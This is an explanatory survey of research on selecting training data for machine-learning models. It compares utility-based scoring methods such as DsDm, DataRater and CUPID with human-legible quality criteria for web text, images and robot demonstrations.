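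A developer who picks the two values with the lowest weights gets 2 and 4, which is the best pair. But a developer who picks the single value with the lowest weight gets 2, when the best choice is 4, which gives a loss of 0. The datamodel predicts a loss of −0.75 for a model trained on the 2 alone, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative. The true loss is 2.

A datamodel can predict very well for subsets of the size it was fitted on and poorly for subsets of other sizes. Ilyas and colleagues therefore fitted datamodels to subsets of several sizes, and found that the datamodels for each size predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better than others.

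### Selecting web text with DsDm

Engstrom and colleagues chose training data for language models with a method called DsDm (dataset selection with datamodels). They estimate a weight for each pair of candidate text and target example, then average each text's weights over the target set. Because the datamodel predicts loss, lower weights are better, so they keep the k texts with the lowest averages.

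Training hundreds of thousands of language models to find the weights would take far too much computation. Engstrom and colleagues instead trained four, each with 125 million parameters, on random samples of about 38% of the pool. They then used the TRAK estimator, which approximates a trained network with a much simpler model whose inputs are the network's gradients. An influence formula works well for the simpler model. TRAK also compresses each gradient from 125 million numbers to 16,384, because the full Hessian would be far too large to store.

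The pool was the English part of C4, cut into pieces of 1,024 tokens. There were four target tasks:

- SQuAD asks questions about passages from Wikipedia.
- Jeopardy consists of trivia questions from the television quiz.
- LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage from a book.
- CS-Algorithms asks whether brackets match and how long a sequence two strings have in common.

The researchers selected data separately for each task, using some of the task's examples to choose the texts and others to test the trained models. They compared DsDm with random selection and with two methods that select text resembling the target: a classifier like the one used to help choose GPT-3's training data, and DSIR, which matches the frequencies of words and short phrases.

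DsDm improved performance on all four tasks. Its 125-million-parameter models matched or beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on randomly selected data with ten times the computation. The two resemblance methods matched DsDm only on LAMBADA, and they did not reliably beat random selection on SQuAD and CS-Algorithms.

#### What the selected text looked like

Some of the text that DsDm ranked in the top 0.01% looks like rubbish. For SQuAD, it included an advertisement for leather sofas in Toronto and a dictionary entry that ends in repeated lines such as "There can be adventurer profiles". For Jeopardy, one excerpt repeats "ireland's national flower photo" dozens of times. Near the bottom of the SQuAD ranking were an interview with a machine-learning researcher and part of a Shakespeare play, both with stray numbers in the text. Most people would probably have reversed these rankings.

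Engstrom and colleagues checked that the lowest-ranked text was bad for training by training a model on it. The model did much worse than one trained on random text, even though the lowest-ranked excerpts often contained questions and answers, as SQuAD does. The researchers compare such excerpts to mislabelled examples and suggest that leaving them out may account for part of DsDm's success.

The excerpts do not show that models need strange text. Each contains about 500 characters of a piece that is usually 3,000 to 6,000 characters long, and the rest may be more sensible. DSIR also picked strange text, including long strings of random characters for CS-Algorithms. These resemble the strings in that task, but DSIR still did no better than random selection.

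LAMBADA is more puzzling. Its passages come from books, and the excerpts that DSIR ranked highest for it are fiction. The excerpts that DsDm ranked lowest are also fiction, yet the two methods did about equally well on this task. The three excerpts available from each end of each ranking are too few to explain why.

#### Does it help on other tasks?

Developers usually want a model that can do more than the tasks they used to select its data. Engstrom and colleagues therefore selected texts for SQuAD, Jeopardy and LAMBADA together, trained larger models on them, and tested the models on fifteen other benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models, except in the last row.

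| Selection method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 36.3 |
| Classifier, trained to recognise "high-quality" text | 35.6 |
| DSIR, aimed at the same "high-quality" text | 35.2 |
| Removing near-duplicates | 36.4 |
| DsDm | 38.3 |
| Random, with twice the computation (1.8 billion parameters) | 38.3 |

DsDm's data therefore helped about as much as doubling the computation. DsDm's target tasks were more like the benchmarks than Wikipedia and books are, which might have given it an unfair advantage. To test this, the researchers gave the classifier and DSIR the same three target tasks, and neither beat random selection.

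The improvement was uneven. Accuracy on questions about news articles rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, and most of the other gains were also in reading comprehension and general knowledge, the skills that SQuAD and Jeopardy test. Accuracy fell from 44.9% to 42.3% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description.

This is strong evidence against the common guess that good training text resembles Wikipedia and books. It is weaker evidence against legible criteria in general, because the classifier and DSIR score text on resemblance, which is hard for a person to check. The researchers also did not compare DsDm with a written scale like the one behind FineWeb-Edu.

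The twofold gain also excludes the computation used to choose the data. Engstrom and colleagues' figures imply that the selection took more than four times as much computation as training one 1.3-billion-parameter model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. They argue that this is worthwhile in practice because developers train much larger models and can reuse the scores. That argument depends on data chosen using small models also helping much larger ones. Data chosen using 125-million-parameter models helped a model ten times their size, but the experiment didn't test anything larger.

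### Learning to score with DataRater

DsDm computes a weight for each text in a fixed pool. Calian and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model to read a text and predict its value directly, so that it could also score new text. They call this model a DataRater. It learns as follows:

1. The DataRater gives each text in a batch a score, φ.
2. A formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of a text is e^φ divided by the sum of e^φ over the batch.
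3. A language model takes two training steps on the batch, in which texts with larger weights have more effect.
4. The researchers measure the language model's loss on held-out text.
5. They calculate how that loss would have changed if each score had been slightly higher, and adjust the DataRater to lower the loss.

The fifth step is possible because each training update is differentiable, so a computer can calculate slopes from the held-out loss back through the language model's updates to the scores. This is like an influence calculation for a model that is still learning. With the three numbers, starting from θ = 5 and equal weights, the method would raise the score of the 2 the most, raise the score of the 4 a little, and lower the score of the 9.

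Here the held-out text came from the same dataset as the training text, so the DataRater learned which parts of a dataset help a model predict the rest of it, without using a benchmark. The DataRater had 50 million parameters and learned from eight language models with 400 million parameters each.

Calian and colleagues trained one DataRater for each of three datasets. They tried discarding between 10% and 90% of the text and chose the share that gave the lowest held-out loss. The best share to discard was 75% for the Pile, a large and lightly filtered collection, 50% for a version of C4 without its cleaning rules, and 10% for C4 itself. The same shares were best for all four language model sizes they tried, from 50 million to 1 billion parameters.

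They then compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered text on seven measures. Filtering improved 73 of the 84 results. In the best case, a model with 1 billion parameters matched its unfiltered counterpart with 46.6% less computation, after accounting for the computation used to run the filter. Training the DataRater took about 58% as much computation as training one such model, so even in the best case it saves computation overall only if it is used to train at least two models.

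#### What it discarded

Unlike DsDm's selections, the DataRater's ratings mostly look sensible. Its low-scoring text from the Pile included garbled characters, errors from scanned documents, large stretches of blank space, tables of numbers, text entirely in capitals and private encryption keys. Nobody had specified any of these as signs of poor text. In an earlier test, scores also fell as the researchers replaced more of the tokens with random ones.

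It also gave low scores to text in languages other than English. The Pile is more than 97% English, so text in other languages does little to help a model predict the rest of it. The low scores are therefore correct for this target set, though a developer who wanted a multilingual model would consider them a serious mistake.

People could have written rules against most of this material, and for C4 they already had. In a rough comparison, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 35.0% on HellaSwag when trained on the uncleaned version of C4, 36.9% when the DataRater filtered that version, and 50.3% when trained on the version cleaned with hand-written rules. The hand-written rules also did better than the DataRater on the other four benchmarks.

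This comparison is not entirely fair to the DataRater, which learned to predict uncleaned web text and did improve at that. But it shows that precisely measuring the wrong target can be less useful than applying a crude rule written by someone who has a good idea of the model's purpose.

#### Scoring unfamiliar data

A learned scorer would be most valuable if it worked on data it had never seen. In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, Du, Li and Yang (2026) point out that Calian and colleagues trained a separate DataRater for each dataset, and that nobody had reported a scorer of this kind transferring to new data. They analyze ScaleBiO, a closely related method that also weights examples by their effect on a target set, and trace the lack of transfer to the way such scorers learn.

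In that method, an example gains weight only if its value is above the weighted average. Suppose three examples have values 3, 2.5 and 1. With equal weights, the average is about 2.2, so the first two gain weight. The average then rises, and once it passes 2.5, the second example starts to lose weight, although it is as useful as before. Eventually nearly all the weight goes to the first. A scorer trained this way for too long can no longer distinguish good examples from bad ones, even in its own training set.

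Du and colleagues' alternative, TESS, removes the competition. They train one language model on the training set alone and another on both the training set and the target set. The value of an example is then

value = loss under the first model − loss under the second

A high value means that learning about the target also made the example easier to predict, which suggests that the two have something in common. The scorer learns to predict this value for each example separately. In experiments on safety and instruction following, the scorer transferred to new datasets, from part of a collection to the whole, and from smaller models to larger ones. But the original question was how much the example helps with the target. This value measures the reverse, which is probably related but is not the same quantity.

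### Choosing the target

Utility criteria still require human judgment about the target set, but defenders can reasonably say this is a better use of people's time. A team can read and argue about a few target tasks, but not 217 million pieces of text. The tasks are also closer to what developers care about, such as whether a model can answer questions about a document.

The choice of target has large effects, however. When Engstrom and colleagues selected data for LAMBADA alone, the resulting models knew less about the world than models trained on randomly selected text. Selecting for all three tasks gave the best overall accuracy. In an experiment with fine-tuning data, Calian and colleagues used human-curated conversations as the target, and the DataRater strongly favoured forums, podcasts and the question site Quora.

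*SkillRater* (2026) extends the DataRater to models that handle both images and text. Instead of combining every goal into a single score, it trains separate raters for understanding images, reading the text in them, and science and mathematics, so an example can be valuable for one ability and useless for another.

A text's value may also change during training, since a model gains little from text it can already predict. When Calian and colleagues gave the DataRater information about the language model's current state, the weights it gave to broad categories of text changed as training went on. For models that write code, *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares influence scores across stages of training and programming tasks to test whether a fixed filter is adequate. It also checks whether loss tracks success on real programming tasks, since a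 utility score based on loss is of little use otherwise.

A badly chosen target can do harm that is hard to see in an average score. Calian and colleagues warn that if the held-out text underrepresents some groups of people, a DataRater may learn to give low scores to text about them, and models trained on the remaining data may treat those groups less fairly. They recommend auditing the objective and the selected data before releasing a dataset, so a person would still have to read some of the text.

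## Do the two disagree about web text?

DsDm's strange selections suggest that people are bad at picking training text, but Engstrom and colleagues never asked people to pick any. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) did so in *DataComp-LM*, through a competition called DCLM. Participants all select from the same 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and train models by the same recipe, so differences in the results should come from the data.

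### Asking people what is useful

Sixteen AI graduate students and professors labelled 499 web pages as good or bad for training a language model, with three people labelling each page. Hand-written rules had already removed the most obvious junk. The instructions encouraged the raters to look at the tasks the models would be tested on, and to consider whether a page would help with requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish. The examples of good pages included a noodle recipe and a padded article on the pros and cons of buying a travel guide. The examples of bad pages were the dial-in details for a church prayer line and an advertisement for a radio show about 1980s rock.

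Pairs of raters agreed 71% of the time on average, and all three raters agreed on 281 pages. Random guessing would have produced 50% agreement between pairs and about 125 unanimous pages, so the raters had a shared but loose idea of what makes a page useful.

The researchers then checked how well automatic filters matched the majority label. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose two good pages score 0.9 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The good page scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 75%. A filter that scores at random gets about 50%.

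They also trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each filter's selection and measured its CORE score, an average over 22 tasks. CORE rescales each task so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. On a test with four options per question, for example, 40% accuracy becomes 100 × (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20.

The filter that agreed most with the raters was a language model, Mistral-7B, prompted to judge whether each page was suitable for training. Its ROC-AUC was about 82%, but the model trained on its selection had a CORE score of only about 28.5. Several much simpler classifiers, which use only words and pairs of neighbouring words, had a ROC-AUC of about 73%, but the models trained on their selections scored above 31. The simple classifiers that led to the best and worst models agreed with the raters about equally well. On most individual tasks, agreement with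 the raters also had no visible connection to model performance.

Mistral's prompt closely resembled the raters' instructions. Both mentioned letters, poems and emails, and both warned against harmful content. The high agreement therefore partly shows that a model and some people can follow the same instructions. It also suggests that the CORE score was low because the criterion was a poor guide, not because Mistral misread it.

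The evidence is indirect, because 499 pages are far too few to train a model on. ROC-AUC also counts every pair of pages, while these filters kept only about the top 15%, so a filter could agree with people overall but differ on which pages belong in that top 15%. Li and colleagues could not properly measure how much results vary between training runs, so small gaps between filters deserve little weight. They suspect, but did not test, that people choose too narrow a range of text. This would fit with QuRating, where taking only the highest-rated documents did worse than sampling more widely.

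### Which examples to imitate

The simple classifiers learn to tell 200,000 positive examples from 200,000 ordinary web pages. The choice of positive examples made a large difference. Li and colleagues kept the 10% of pages that each classifier ranked highest and trained models with about 7 billion parameters on them.

| Positive examples | CORE score |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and upvoted explanations | 41.0 |
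| No classifier | 38.3 |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 34.7 |

Selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia worked worse than using no classifier. This matches the DsDm experiments, where classifiers meant to pick conventionally good text did slightly worse than random selection.

Half of the winning examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and half came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers used only forum questions that Reddit's voters had scored at least 3 and whose best answer scored at least 5. A strict cutoff for keeping pages also helped. Loosening it to the top 15% of pages lowered the CORE score to 39.8, and loosening it to the top 20% lowered the score to 38.7.

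### A legible criterion in disguise?

The winning classifier scores a page by its resemblance to examples that the developers chose for their results, so it does not apply a utility criterion as defined so far. Reddit readers had voted for half of those examples. Perhaps the classifier applies a criterion that people could have stated, such as "reads like a clear answer to a question", and the raters were given the wrong wording.

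Mistral's prompt is weak evidence against this. It included a similar question, about whether the page teaches how to handle open-ended tasks, and still led to a worse model. But that was one of four questions, and a page only had to satisfy most of them.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Organize the Web*. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, with readable names such as "Health" and "Tutorial". A quality filter changes the mix of these categories, and they measured how much of its benefit came from the mix alone. For FineWeb-Edu's classifier, copying the mix without using the scores to choose pages preserved up to 84% of the gain. For the DCLM classifier, this worked considerably worse, so a list of the kinds of pages the DCLM classifier favours leaves out much of what makes it useful. Describing its preference as "more answers and explanations" is not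 enough, though a more detailed description might do better.

The two classifiers also favour different websites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which presents a dataset that combines several filters, reports that the classifiers' top 1,000 websites in one snapshot of Common Crawl had only 368 in common. Two filters can both improve a model even when they favour different websites.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues found that the written criterion came close to the DCLM classifier, and then matched it. They used each to select from the same pages, trained models with a billion parameters and averaged accuracy over nine tasks. They also adjusted the mix of topics and formats. To find a good mix, they trained 512 tiny models on different mixes and fitted a function that predicted loss on the MMLU and HellaSwag benchmarks.

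| Filter | Average accuracy (%) | With the adjusted mix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond basic cleaning | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu (written scale) | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| DCLM classifier | 55.1 | 56.1 |

The best row uses an educational scale and categories that people can read and check. Measured utility determined only how many tutorials or academic papers to include. The 0.1-point gap is too small to matter, so the DCLM classifier's illegible criterion gave it no advantage once the mix was right, at least for models of this size.

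### Why good text is a poor template

Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple found that strict filtering can improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting the trusted text that the filter is built to match. An invented example shows how this follows from scoring each kind of text by its share of the trusted collection divided by its share of the web.

| Kind of text | Share of trusted collection | Share of web | Ratio |
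|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| B | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| C | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Junk | 0% | 39% | 0 |

A filter that drops only the junk keeps 61% of the web, and the remaining text is closer to the trusted collection. If the filter keeps only the top 11%, it loses all of A, which is half of the trusted collection. If it keeps only the top 1%, just C remains, and a model trained on C alone will be bad at predicting most of the trusted collection.

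Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in models with 350 million parameters. As they made the filter stricter, the loss on the trusted collection first fell and then rose for every collection they tried except a set of questions from the ARC science test. In their summary for ICML 2026, they explain that the filter unintentionally removes parts of the collection it was designed to imitate.

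To check this, they divided one trusted collection, KnowledgePile, into ten equal groups by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions of the top group and sharply worsened predictions of the bottom one. The higher-scoring groups also tended to be more similar to the ARC questions, so the filter favored the text that resembled the test.

They then tried a method that imitates the trusted collection more closely by matching how often each kind of text appears. When the trusted collection was OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, the resulting models predicted it better but did worse on the science questions. Models trained with this method did better on the questions only when the trusted collection was the test itself.

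Another of their experiments is close to a comparison between a loose filter and a strict one, which makes its result less striking. A model trained on filtered text scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained directly on a large "high-quality" set. The "high-quality" set was the top 20% of web text according to an earlier classifier, and the filtered text was the top 1% according to a second one.

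The researchers last tested whether the scores measure quality in any general sense. If they do, models trained on better text should perform better even on worse text, because better text is easier to learn from. This mostly held on an artificial scale made by varying the share of documents with shuffled words. Models trained on sets with fewer shuffled documents generally beat models trained on sets with more, even when tested on the messier text. It did not hold for the classifier's scores, since models trained on some mid-scoring pages predicted the top-scoring 5% better than models trained on that 5% did.

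All this makes a filter's success poor evidence that its developers chose good examples. The researchers conclude that filtering mainly helps by removing bad text, and advise against hunting for a tiny "golden" subset. (The DCLM result, where the top 10% beat the top 20%, suggests that fairly strict filtering can still pay.)

### What the benchmarks reward

The raters had the vague and difficult task of predicting what would help a model, rather than checking a page against a stated standard. The DCLM study therefore tested people's guesses about utility. It is weak evidence about whether a criterion such as "educational" would work, and there is good evidence that this one does. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next-best dataset that Penedo and colleagues compared needed about 300 billion to do the same. Encyclopedic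 style may explain some of this gain, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raised the classifier's average score in all 26 subject areas they examined just by rewriting pages.

Another objection is that the models were small. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data and found that CORE scores for models with 1.4 billion parameters correlated at 0.92 with those for models with about 7 billion, so a complete reversal is unlikely within this range. However, they never tried the prompted filter at the larger size, because running it on that much text would have been expensive.

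A more serious worry is that a classifier trained on questions and answers may select pages that teach a model how to take tests, since benchmarks consist largely of questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the DCLM dataset scored 48.9 on CORE, compared with 41.9 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU, the DCLM model led by close to 10 points when the models had to pick the letter of the right option. When they were scored on the probabilities they gave to the full answers, the two did about equally well. Knowing how to answer with a letter could therefore explain part of the lead. But the second method also gave several stronger models nearly identical scores, so it may not be sensitive enough to detect a real difference. The two datasets also differ in how the web text was processed, so this comparison isolates the effect of the filters less well than the one by Wettig, Lo and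 colleagues.

The choice of benchmark matters even among question sets. In that cleaner comparison, FineWeb-Edu's filter raised accuracy on MMLU from 30.3% to 34.3% but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.5% to 56.0%. The best mix for MMLU contained much more science, history and academic writing, while the best mix for HellaSwag contained more tutorials and pages about hobbies and fashion. FineWeb-Edu's filter cuts back on entertainment and travel, so it is not surprising that it helps more with exams than with common sense.

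Someone who wants a model to write well may reach a different verdict again. *Gaperon* filtered text for linguistic quality to train a set of models with up to 24 billion parameters. The models wrote more fluent and coherent text but did poorly on benchmarks. Further training on data that included the test sets brought their scores back to a competitive level but made their writing somewhat worse. Selecting text for a quality that people can recognise did improve that quality in the models' writing, but the benchmarks did not measure it.

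### When computation is plentiful

All of these comparisons assume that a developer can train on only a small part of the web. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, removed that limit. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text and made five filtered versions of it, with filters ranging from keeping only English pages to the full DCLM procedure. They trained models of several sizes on each version for as many passes as were useful, then measured loss on three other text collections.

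The unfiltered text was the worst of the six datasets with little computation but the best with enough. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with it than with any filtered version, while a model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of doing better with it than with most of the filtered versions. The DCLM procedure left only about 14 million tokens, which might have been an unfair disadvantage, so the researchers gave it 100 million, but the unfiltered text still gave better results.

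They then deliberately made the data worse by adding web pages with the words in random order, which any rater would have rejected. The smallest model performed worse, but a model with 330 million parameters performed better with the shuffled pages than without them, even when there was more shuffled text than original text. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large enough model can apparently learn something from that.

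So a page's utility depends on the model's size and training length as well as on the target set. A rater could not tell whether the shuffled page is good training data by reading it, however carefully.

This is not yet a reason for developers to stop filtering. Larger samples of unfiltered text needed more passes before they gave better results than filtered text. For a model with a billion parameters, it took about one pass with 670 million tokens and ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that training on all 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM pool would beat training on text cleaned with hand-written rules at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs, and they extrapolated from models of at most 7 billion parameters. Under tighter compute budgets, filtering can help considerably. Fang et al., in *Datasets,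 Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to ten passes over strictly filtered data could beat a single pass over a dataset ten times larger.

One legible criterion, factual accuracy, may still matter even with unlimited computation. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages said so. They think such pages are rare. In a small check on four subjects, pages supporting the right answer to an exam question outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one.

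### How large the disagreement is

People's standards and measured utility agree on most web text at today's compute budgets. Human-readable rules on matters such as language and repetition remove 87% of the tokens in raw Common Crawl, and models with limited compute perform better as a result. The raters never saw most of the removed text and had to choose among the remaining pages, where both a recipe and a dull article on travel guides count as good.

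Among those pages, the two disagree moderately. In one set of DCLM experiments with 1.4-billion-parameter models, the CORE score was 27.5 without a further filter, 28.6 with the prompted filter that agreed most with people, and 30.2 with the best simple classifier. The prompted filter achieved about 40% of the classifier's improvement. In the comparison by Wettig, Lo and colleagues, the educational scale achieved about 75% of the DCLM classifier's improvement, and adjusting the mix closed the rest of the gap.

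The difference between 40% and 75% suggests that the main weakness is in people's predictions of what a model needs. When developers asked about a specific quality and used training results to decide whether it mattered, they got most of the benefit and kept a standard that anyone can check. The comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different tasks and base datasets. A more direct test could use the 499 labelled pages that Li and colleagues released. The same kind of raters could score those pages for educational value, and researchers could see whether filters that match the new scores train better models.

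## Do they disagree about images and robot demonstrations?

Web text is a difficult test case because even people with the same instructions agree only loosely about which pages are good. Human judgment provides a firmer standard for images. For decades, researchers have shown people a photograph and a damaged copy, asked them to rate the copy, and averaged the ratings. In *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026) found that very few dimensions can account for such judgments.

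People give a blurry copy of an image a low rating. The machine-oriented alternative is to run already trained vision models on the original and the copy and see whether their answers change. Daras and colleagues asked a different question about blurry photographs, since they used them to train models.

### Do models keep their answers?

Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, use two scores. Write x for the original image, x′ for the damaged copy, m₁ to mₙ for the models, and g for the right answer. When the task is to name the main object, the scores are

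consistency = α₁[m₁(x′) = m₁(x)] + … + αₙ[mₙ(x′) = mₙ(x)]

accuracy = α₁[m₁(x′) = g] + … + αₙ[mₙ(x′) = g]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights α add up to 1 and are larger for models with better benchmark results.

Suppose four models with equal weights look at a photograph of a dog, then at a blurred copy and a brightened copy.

| | Original | Blurred | Brightened |
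|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | dog | dog | dog |
| Model 2 | dog | dog | dog |
| Model 3 | dog | wolf | dog |
| Model 4 | wolf | wolf | dog |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |

The blurred and brightened copies each change one answer, so they have the same consistency, but the blur introduces a mistake and the brightening corrects one. The original scores only 0.75 on accuracy because Model 4 gets it wrong. Accuracy therefore reflects both damage to the image and the models' weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found accuracy harder to predict than consistency.

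They started with 10,000 photographs and made 250 damaged copies of each, for a total of 2.5 million images. The damage came in ten types, including blur, fog, noise and heavy compression, and its strength could differ between the main object and the background. They ran 75 models on the copies: 40 that name the main object, 20 that draw boxes around objects, and 15 that trace objects' outlines.

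They then tested how well existing quality measures predicted a combination of the two scores. The table gives rank correlations for three of the seven existing measures and for a new one. PSNR measures pixel differences between the two images. DISTS compares their structure and texture in a way meant to match human perception, and MANIQA was trained on human ratings.

| Measure | Naming | Finding | Outlining |
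|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| MANIQA | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| DISTS (best of the seven at naming and outlining) | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| New measure, trained on the models' responses | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The existing measures did poorly, but the comparison favours the new one, which had trained on damaged images from the same database. The study also didn't ask people to rate the images, so some of the gap may exist because the measures predict human ratings badly for this kind of damage, not because people and models differ.

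### Which damage matters

Much of the gap comes from where the damage is. For naming the main object, DISTS had a correlation of 0.51 when the damage was uniform, but only 0.22 when it was mostly in the background. Measures like this compare whole images, so a ruined background lowers the score even if the models can still recognise the object. The score can also stay high when the object is badly damaged but the background is nearly clean. In one such example, the copy scored 0.81 on SSIM, an older measure that gives identical images a 1, but the models' score was 0.05.

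A person who wanted to know whether a model would recognise a dog in a picture would look at the dog. People's answers to "Can you still tell what this picture shows?" might predict models' performance much better than their answers to "How good does this picture look?" They probably wouldn't predict it perfectly, since earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues cite found that people recognise objects in damaged pictures more reliably than neural networks do.

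The kind of damage also matters. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment*, applied 30 kinds of damage to 1,000 images and adjusted the strength so that each kind looked about equally bad to people. Lens blur still did the models a lot of harm and brightening did very little, which suggests that human ratings are not a good guide to what models need. Blur is therefore a good reason to reject a picture that a model has to interpret, but overexposure may not be.

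The Machine Preference Database covers seven tasks and uses 15 general models that handle images and text, and 15 specialised ones. In one example, a severely pixelated mountain landscape has a human rating of 1.40 out of 5 but a machine score of 3.51, because the models outlined and described the mountains almost as they had before the pixelation. In another, a picture of a spaceship with slightly stronger colours has a human rating of 4.21 but a machine score of 2.86; a model had mistaken the spaceship for a jellyfish.

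The models also disagree with each other more than people do. When 15 people rated 500 of the images, the average rank correlation between two people was 0.76. Between two models it was 0.62 on average, and only 0.37 when they gave short answers to questions about an image. So an image can be good enough for one model and not for another. Averages over many models are more consistent. When Wang and colleagues scored images with a random 80% of their models and again with the remaining 20%, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 or higher on every task.

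Li, Tian and colleagues also trained twelve quality measures on machine scores and tested them on human ratings, and vice versa. The measures trained on machine scores predicted human ratings fairly well, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.86. Those trained on human ratings predicted machine scores with correlations of 0.18 to 0.62 for severe damage and 0.08 to 0.51 for mild damage. This suggests that machine scores contain much of the information in human ratings, but that human ratings don't contain much of the information in machine scores. However, the machine dataset was more than twice the size of either human one, which may explain part of the difference.

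Newer results make the gap look smaller. In *ML-CLIPSim*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of damaged copies of an image with nearly equal pixel error. For each pair, they recorded the share of models whose output changed less for one copy than for the other. LPIPS, a measure designed to match human perception, predicted these shares with a rank correlation of 0.71. The measure they trained on such pairs reached 0.79.

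LPIPS had done much worse in Wang and colleagues' tests, with overall correlations of 0.32 for naming objects and 0.53 for finding them, but these rose to 0.51 and 0.73 when the damage was uniform. The two studies' results are therefore closer than the headline figures suggest, although scoring a single image isn't quite the same as comparing two. Human-oriented measures seem to be a reasonable guide when the whole picture is damaged, but a bad one when the damage is local or mild.

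### The precedent of face recognition

Researchers in biometrics, the automatic recognition of faces and fingerprints, faced this problem much earlier. Wang and colleagues trace machine-oriented quality to their work, in which a good facial image is one that lets a system recognise the person. In 2007, Grother and Tabassi of NIST, the US standards institute, proposed testing a quality score by discarding the lowest-scoring images and seeing how quickly matching errors fall.

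Someone taking a passport photograph needs to know what to change, so a low utility score alone is of little help. The ISO/IEC 29794 standards for biometric samples therefore cover both an overall score for how useful a face image is for recognition and separate measures of defects such as uneven lighting or closed eyes. A border agency can use the overall score to decide whether to accept the picture, and the photographer can use the defect measures to take a better one.

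This arrangement works well because anyone can retake a photograph. It is less useful for web pages or old recordings, which can only be kept or discarded.

### Patterns that people do not see

People and models can disagree about an image because models use patterns that mean nothing to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered training pictures very slightly so that a classifier put each one in a randomly chosen category, then relabelled each picture with that category. To a person, most of the labels were wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. But a new classifier trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten categories.

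The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats. Damage could destroy these patterns without changing how an image looks, or make the image look terrible while leaving them intact. A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), found that these patterns are much less useful to models that learn without labels, so they may partly reflect one way of training. The patterns also don't explain why damage to backgrounds matters so much. The fact that quality measures compare the whole picture, while the models' task concerns one object, is enough to explain that.

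### Scoring a demonstration by the robot's success

Robots can learn tasks by imitating demonstrations, which people usually record by steering the robot remotely. Some operators are more skilled than others, so the natural way to choose demonstrations is to keep the competent ones. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's chance of success.

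They can't simply use influence on the loss, because the loss measures how closely the policy imitates people, and a close imitation can still fail. A small error early on can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covers. Their method works as follows:

1. They train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task 100 times in simulation or 25 times in the real world. A success counts as +1 and a failure as −1.
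3. For every action in these attempts, an influence calculation estimates how much more likely the action would have been if a given demonstration had had more weight in training.
4. They add up these influences over each attempt, multiply the sum by the result, and average over the attempts.

Leaving out a correction for length, the score is

score of a demonstration = average of (result × total influence on the robot's actions)

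For example, suppose there is one successful attempt and one failed one. If demonstration A has a total influence of 3 on the actions in the success and 1 on those in the failure, its score is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If demonstration B has influences of 1 and 3, its score is −1, and it is the one to remove. The method works even without any successes, because it can penalise the demonstrations that led to the failures.

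#### Demonstrations of mixed quality

Agia and colleagues first compared CUPID with DemInf, which favours demonstrations that are varied but predictable. They used three simulated tasks from RoboMimic, a benchmark that labels each demonstration by quality. When removing bad demonstrations, DemInf kept the ones with the best labels. Policies trained on CUPID's choices succeeded at least as often as those trained on DemInf's, even though CUPID's choices had worse labels.

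The best results came from giving equal weight to CUPID's score and a second score that penalises demonstrations with erratic influences. In three of five comparisons, this combination beat a selection based on the quality labels. On a difficult task for two robot arms, it used less than a third of the 300 demonstrations and still beat the published policy. Agia and colleagues call the second score a quality measure, but they calculate it from influences too, so these results aren't evidence for adding human judgment.

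The benefit of selection depended on the task. For lifting an object, the simplest task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. For another task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, even if the demonstration had a low rating. A clumsy demonstration may still help if the task tolerates errors. When a real robot had to tie a knot, where precision mattered, low-quality demonstrations seemed to do harm. CUPID kept mostly high-quality demonstrations for this task and improved the success rate by 38% on average, and the combined score improved it further.

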